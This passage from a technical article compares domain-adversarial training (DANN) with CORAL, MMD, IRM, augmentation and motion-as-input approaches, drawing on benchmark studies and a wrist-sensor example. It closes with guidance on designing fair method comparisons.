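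Some of JAT's advantage may not come from hiding the domain. Dong and colleagues also trained on one kitchen at a time and tested on the others. An ordinary domain adversary has nothing to distinguish with only one training domain, yet JAT scored 53.5%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training.

### Large pretrained encoders

Many image systems now start from an encoder trained on a huge collection of web images, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. These encoders have made some old benchmarks almost useless for comparing methods. On PACS, ordinary training in DomainBed reached 85.5%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for a simple linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model, so adding an adversary could improve the result by at most 1.4 points.

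Whether a pretrained model does better than ordinary training depends on the task. Without any training on the benchmark, the largest CLIP model that Dong and colleagues tried recognised 91% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoons, compared with 71% for the best trained method. On kitchen actions it scored 33%, far below ordinary training. The pretrained models they tested do not accept vibration signals, so the watch engineer can learn little about accelerometer data from these results.

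High scores may also reflect the images the encoder was trained on, since a collection from the web probably includes sketches and cartoons. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore made a CLIP model partly forget one benchmark, DomainNet, before testing it on 33 other datasets. They then trained it further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

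| Further training | Without an adversary | With DANN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.6% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet and captioned images | 49.0% | 47.5% |

The adversary made the average worse in both cases. With ImageNet alone, either kind of further training did worse than the 45.5% the model got without it. Son and colleagues think that forcing the whole encoder to ignore the domain makes it lose useful features from pretraining.

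The forgetting step gives some support for this, because it used gradient reversal. An adversary tried to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and the encoder learned to prevent it. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell to 45.5%, compared with 49.7% when the same model trained on captioned images without the adversary. Making images resemble noise is a much harsher requirement than making two kinds of image resemble each other, so normal use should do less damage.

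Son and colleagues got better results, 52.1% with the captioned images, by letting the encoder keep its information about style. They added a separate output for style and penalised its correlation with the output used for classification. This fits the air-shower experiment, where the features of a well-adapted network still revealed the domain. Their experiment tested domain generalisation, however, and an adversary that sees unlabelled examples from the new domain might do better.

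### Matching means and covariances

CORAL and MMD pursue the same goal as DANN, features with the same distribution in every domain, but replace the adversary with a formula. CORAL, in the version used in DomainBed, penalises differences in the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the features. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar features are within and between domains:

```
CORAL = ‖m_S − m_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²
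MMD²  = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 · average k(s, t)
```

Here s and s′ are features of random source examples, t and t′ are features of random target examples, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. In domain adaptation, S and T are the seated and walking windows. In domain generalisation, training applies the penalty to pairs of known users.

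CORAL can detect some differences that a linear adversary misses. In the earlier example, seated windows are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and walking windows are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the two numbers rise together when seated and move in opposite directions when walking. The off-diagonal covariances are +1 and −1, which gives a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8. But CORAL would miss the difference between a feature that is always +1 or −1 and one that follows a bell curve with the same mean and spread. MMD with a suitable k detects this difference too.

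CORAL and MMD don't need a second network, so they have no adversary that can fall behind or oscillate. CORAL is therefore sensible to try before DANN, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either CORAL or ordinary training. MMD's low average in DomainBed comes mainly from DomainNet, where it scored 23.4% with a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that some runs failed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported 39.4% in the first version of the study, from 2020. An adversary is worth the trouble when the domains differ in complicated ways that a fixed formula doesn't capture.

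Unequal label rates cause the same problem here as they do with an adversary. If people pinch less often while walking, both formulas penalise a feature that detects pinches.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to have different distributions in different domains, but requires the same linear classifier on those features to be the best one in every domain. In practice, a given feature value should imply the same probability of a pinch for every user.

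The invented pinch data show how IRM differs from DANN. Under covariate shift, a spike is equally good evidence of a pinch in both domains, so IRM does not penalise the spike feature, but DANN does because spikes are more common during walks. Under label shift, a spike is weaker evidence during walks, so IRM penalises it too, although correcting for the pinch rate would be enough. According to Behnam and Wang, IRM's condition suits data in which a hidden factor that differs between domains affects the inputs, and the inputs cause the label. The pinch detector does not fit that description, because the pinch causes the signal.

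IRM needs labels from at least two domains, so it cannot learn from unlabelled walking windows. Its benefit also depends on how the model is selected. IRM should reject the link between colour and label in Colored MNIST, because that link changes from one domain to the next. With oracle validation, it scored 67.7% on this dataset, compared with 57.8% for ordinary training and 57.0% for DANN. With training-domain validation, it beat ordinary training by only half a point.

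### Varying the nuisance in the data

Augmentation changes training examples in ways that should not affect the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it "feature removal", because a network that sees the same label under many versions of a nuisance learns to ignore the nuisance. One example is adding recorded footsteps to seated windows, as *OpenWatch* does with walking signals. Each altered pinch keeps its label, so augmentation cannot teach the network to match pinches with windows that contain none, as adversarial training can.

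Augmentation is the better choice when an engineer can imitate the nuisance realistically. Alterations that don't resemble the nuisance help little. In DomainBed, standard changes to cropping, colour and orientation raised average accuracy by only about half a percentage point, partly because the encoder's pretraining had already included such changes. An engineer can also combine augmentation with an adversary, which handles differences that the imitation leaves out.

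Collecting labelled data under the new conditions costs more but is more dependable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them. For the watch, the engineer could ask people to pinch equally often while sitting and walking. Motion then no longer predicts the label in the training data, so a network is less likely to use it as a shortcut, and adversarial training to hide motion no longer penalises features merely for detecting pinches.

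The motor-fault results show how much the range of training conditions can matter. On one difficult transfer, networks trained under a single operating condition were 2% to 18% accurate, depending on the method, while those trained under three conditions were 71% to 84% accurate on the same target. The networks trained under three conditions also had more data, so variety may not explain the whole improvement, but the improvement is far larger than the gap between methods. With the muscle sensors, too, training on all electrode positions together beat adversarial training, and sliding-window normalisation matched it.

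### Giving the nuisance to the network

An engineer can also do the opposite of DANN and give the network the nuisance as an input. The network can then learn to interpret the rest of the signal differently when the wearer is moving. This suits a nuisance that is hard to separate from the label, as motion is from heart rate.

Kamel, Selim and colleagues (2026), in *BeatFlow-ECG*, used this approach to reconstruct an electrocardiogram, the heart's electrical signal, from a wrist device's optical pulse sensor. To deal with motion, their network also receives the strength of the wrist's acceleration and related measurements. Windows with more motion count more in the loss:

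```
weight of a window = 1 + α · (its motion score, normalised within the batch)
```

The motion score is the standard deviation of the acceleration magnitude within the window, and α sets how much extra weight the score adds. Training also starts with calmer windows and gradually introduces harder ones.

On 15 people, each left out of training in turn, the average error was 0.062, on a scale where the signal in each window has a standard deviation of 1. Without the motion inputs, it rose to 0.078, and the error in heart rate rose from 4.9 to 5.6 beats a minute. Removing the extra weight for high-motion windows also raised the average error, from 0.069 to 0.084, in versions that lacked another part of the loss.

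The network still did much worse when people moved. Its error roughly tripled, from 0.032 in the calmest third of windows to 0.100 in the most active third. A rival network with the same motion inputs had higher errors, which also roughly tripled, from 0.045 to 0.135. Kamel and colleagues did not test a domain adversary. Their "adversarial" baseline generates artificial signals, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' work, and it received no motion data. The study is therefore good evidence for using measured motion, but it doesn't show that this works better than training features to ignore motion.

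Using motion as an input has two requirements that adversarial training does not. The nuisance must be measurable when the device is in use, which is easy for motion but not for the identity of a new user. The training data must also include labelled examples at many levels of the nuisance. If all the labelled windows come from seated people, the motion input barely varies, and the network cannot learn how to respond when motion increases. An adversary can at least use unlabelled windows from people walking.

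The network may also learn how often people pinched during each activity in the recordings. If they pinched in half of the seated windows and a tenth of the walking ones, it will need stronger evidence to detect a pinch during walks. This improves accuracy if real users also pinch less while walking. If the rates differ only because the engineers recorded fewer pinches on the treadmill, the watch will miss some pinches during walks.

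*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* gave image classifiers information about the style, such as the phrase "a pencil sketch". This worked better than ordinary pooled training in most tests, but made hardly any improvement with the largest pretrained encoders.

### A case where only the adversary found anything

In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) report a domain-adaptation test in which DANN was the only method with any success. They combined four databases of mass shootings in the United States. The label was the severity of a past incident, in four bands based on the number of victims. The main measure was recall, the share of highest-band incidents that a classifier found. In the hardest test, they trained on three curated databases and tested on the much larger Gun Violence Archive. The adaptation methods could use the archive's records but not their labels.

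| Method | Average recall on the archive |
|---|---|
| Decision trees without adaptation | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 |
| Reweighting the source examples | 0 |
| DANN | 0.28 |

DANN's best configuration reached 0.47. Classifiers without adaptation could reach 0.20 if the researchers also tuned the decision thresholds.

These recalls rest on only 2 or 11 of the archive's 6,162 records, depending on how the highest band is defined. Sharma and Sharma also acknowledge that DANN achieved high recall by flagging most of the archive. On average, only 0.19% of the records it flagged belonged to that band. Flagging records at random would give 0.03% if the band has 2 records, or 0.18% if it has 11. The reported confidence interval for the gain, 0.11 to 0.47, accounts for variation between configurations and training runs, but not for the small number of severe incidents.

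Sharma and Sharma attribute the result to missing information in the archive, which doesn't record the type of place or the perpetrator's age, gender, race or mental health, so all five fields read "Unknown". They argue that CORAL and reweighting need informative target features, while DANN only needs some combination of features that predicts the label in every domain.

Sharma and Sharma tested the first half of this explanation. When they removed the same five fields from the curated databases, recall on those databases fell to zero, from between 0.54 and 0.80. This is good evidence that missing fields contribute to the failure. They did not test why DANN did better. DANN used a neural network and the other methods used decision trees, so the type of classifier could account for the difference. Training the same neural network with an adversarial weight of zero would have separated the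 effect of adversarial training from that of the classifier. They list the mismatch as a limitation, but the missing-fields experiment they cite in response used only decision trees.

That experiment even gives a reason for doubt. With the five fields removed, the decision trees reached a recall of 0.75 on the archive, and about 0.2% of their flags were correct. Sharma and Sharma dismiss this as flagging nearly everything, yet DANN's flags were no more accurate on average. Little else is possible, because without the five fields a classifier's inputs show at most whether the place was open or closed and whether there were several shooters. The classifier must treat all records with the same two values alike, so it can only flag or ignore large groups.

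### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether an adversary helps, the comparison should change only the adversary. Several things therefore need to be the same:

- **The data.** Both networks need the same labelled examples. In domain adaptation, at least one competitor should also use the unlabelled target data, for example through CORAL. Otherwise, the result may only show the value of having those data.
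- **The network.** This includes its size, pretraining and augmentation. Pretraining data that already cover the target domain can hide differences between methods.
- **The training.** The best control is the same program with the adversarial weight set to zero, run for the same number of steps.
- **The tuning.** Each method should get the same number of trials and the same selection rule. In DomainBed, changing the rule moved ordinary training's average by up to 5.5 points. If one method uses target labels to choose its settings, or one of the label-free rules, the others should too.
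- **The test.** The test domains should be the same, and repeated runs should include the search for settings as well as new starting weights. For wearables, researchers should report the change for each person.

For a fair comparison between using an adversary and collecting more labels, the first condition should be the same budget instead of the same data, because unlabelled recordings are much cheaper than labelled ones.
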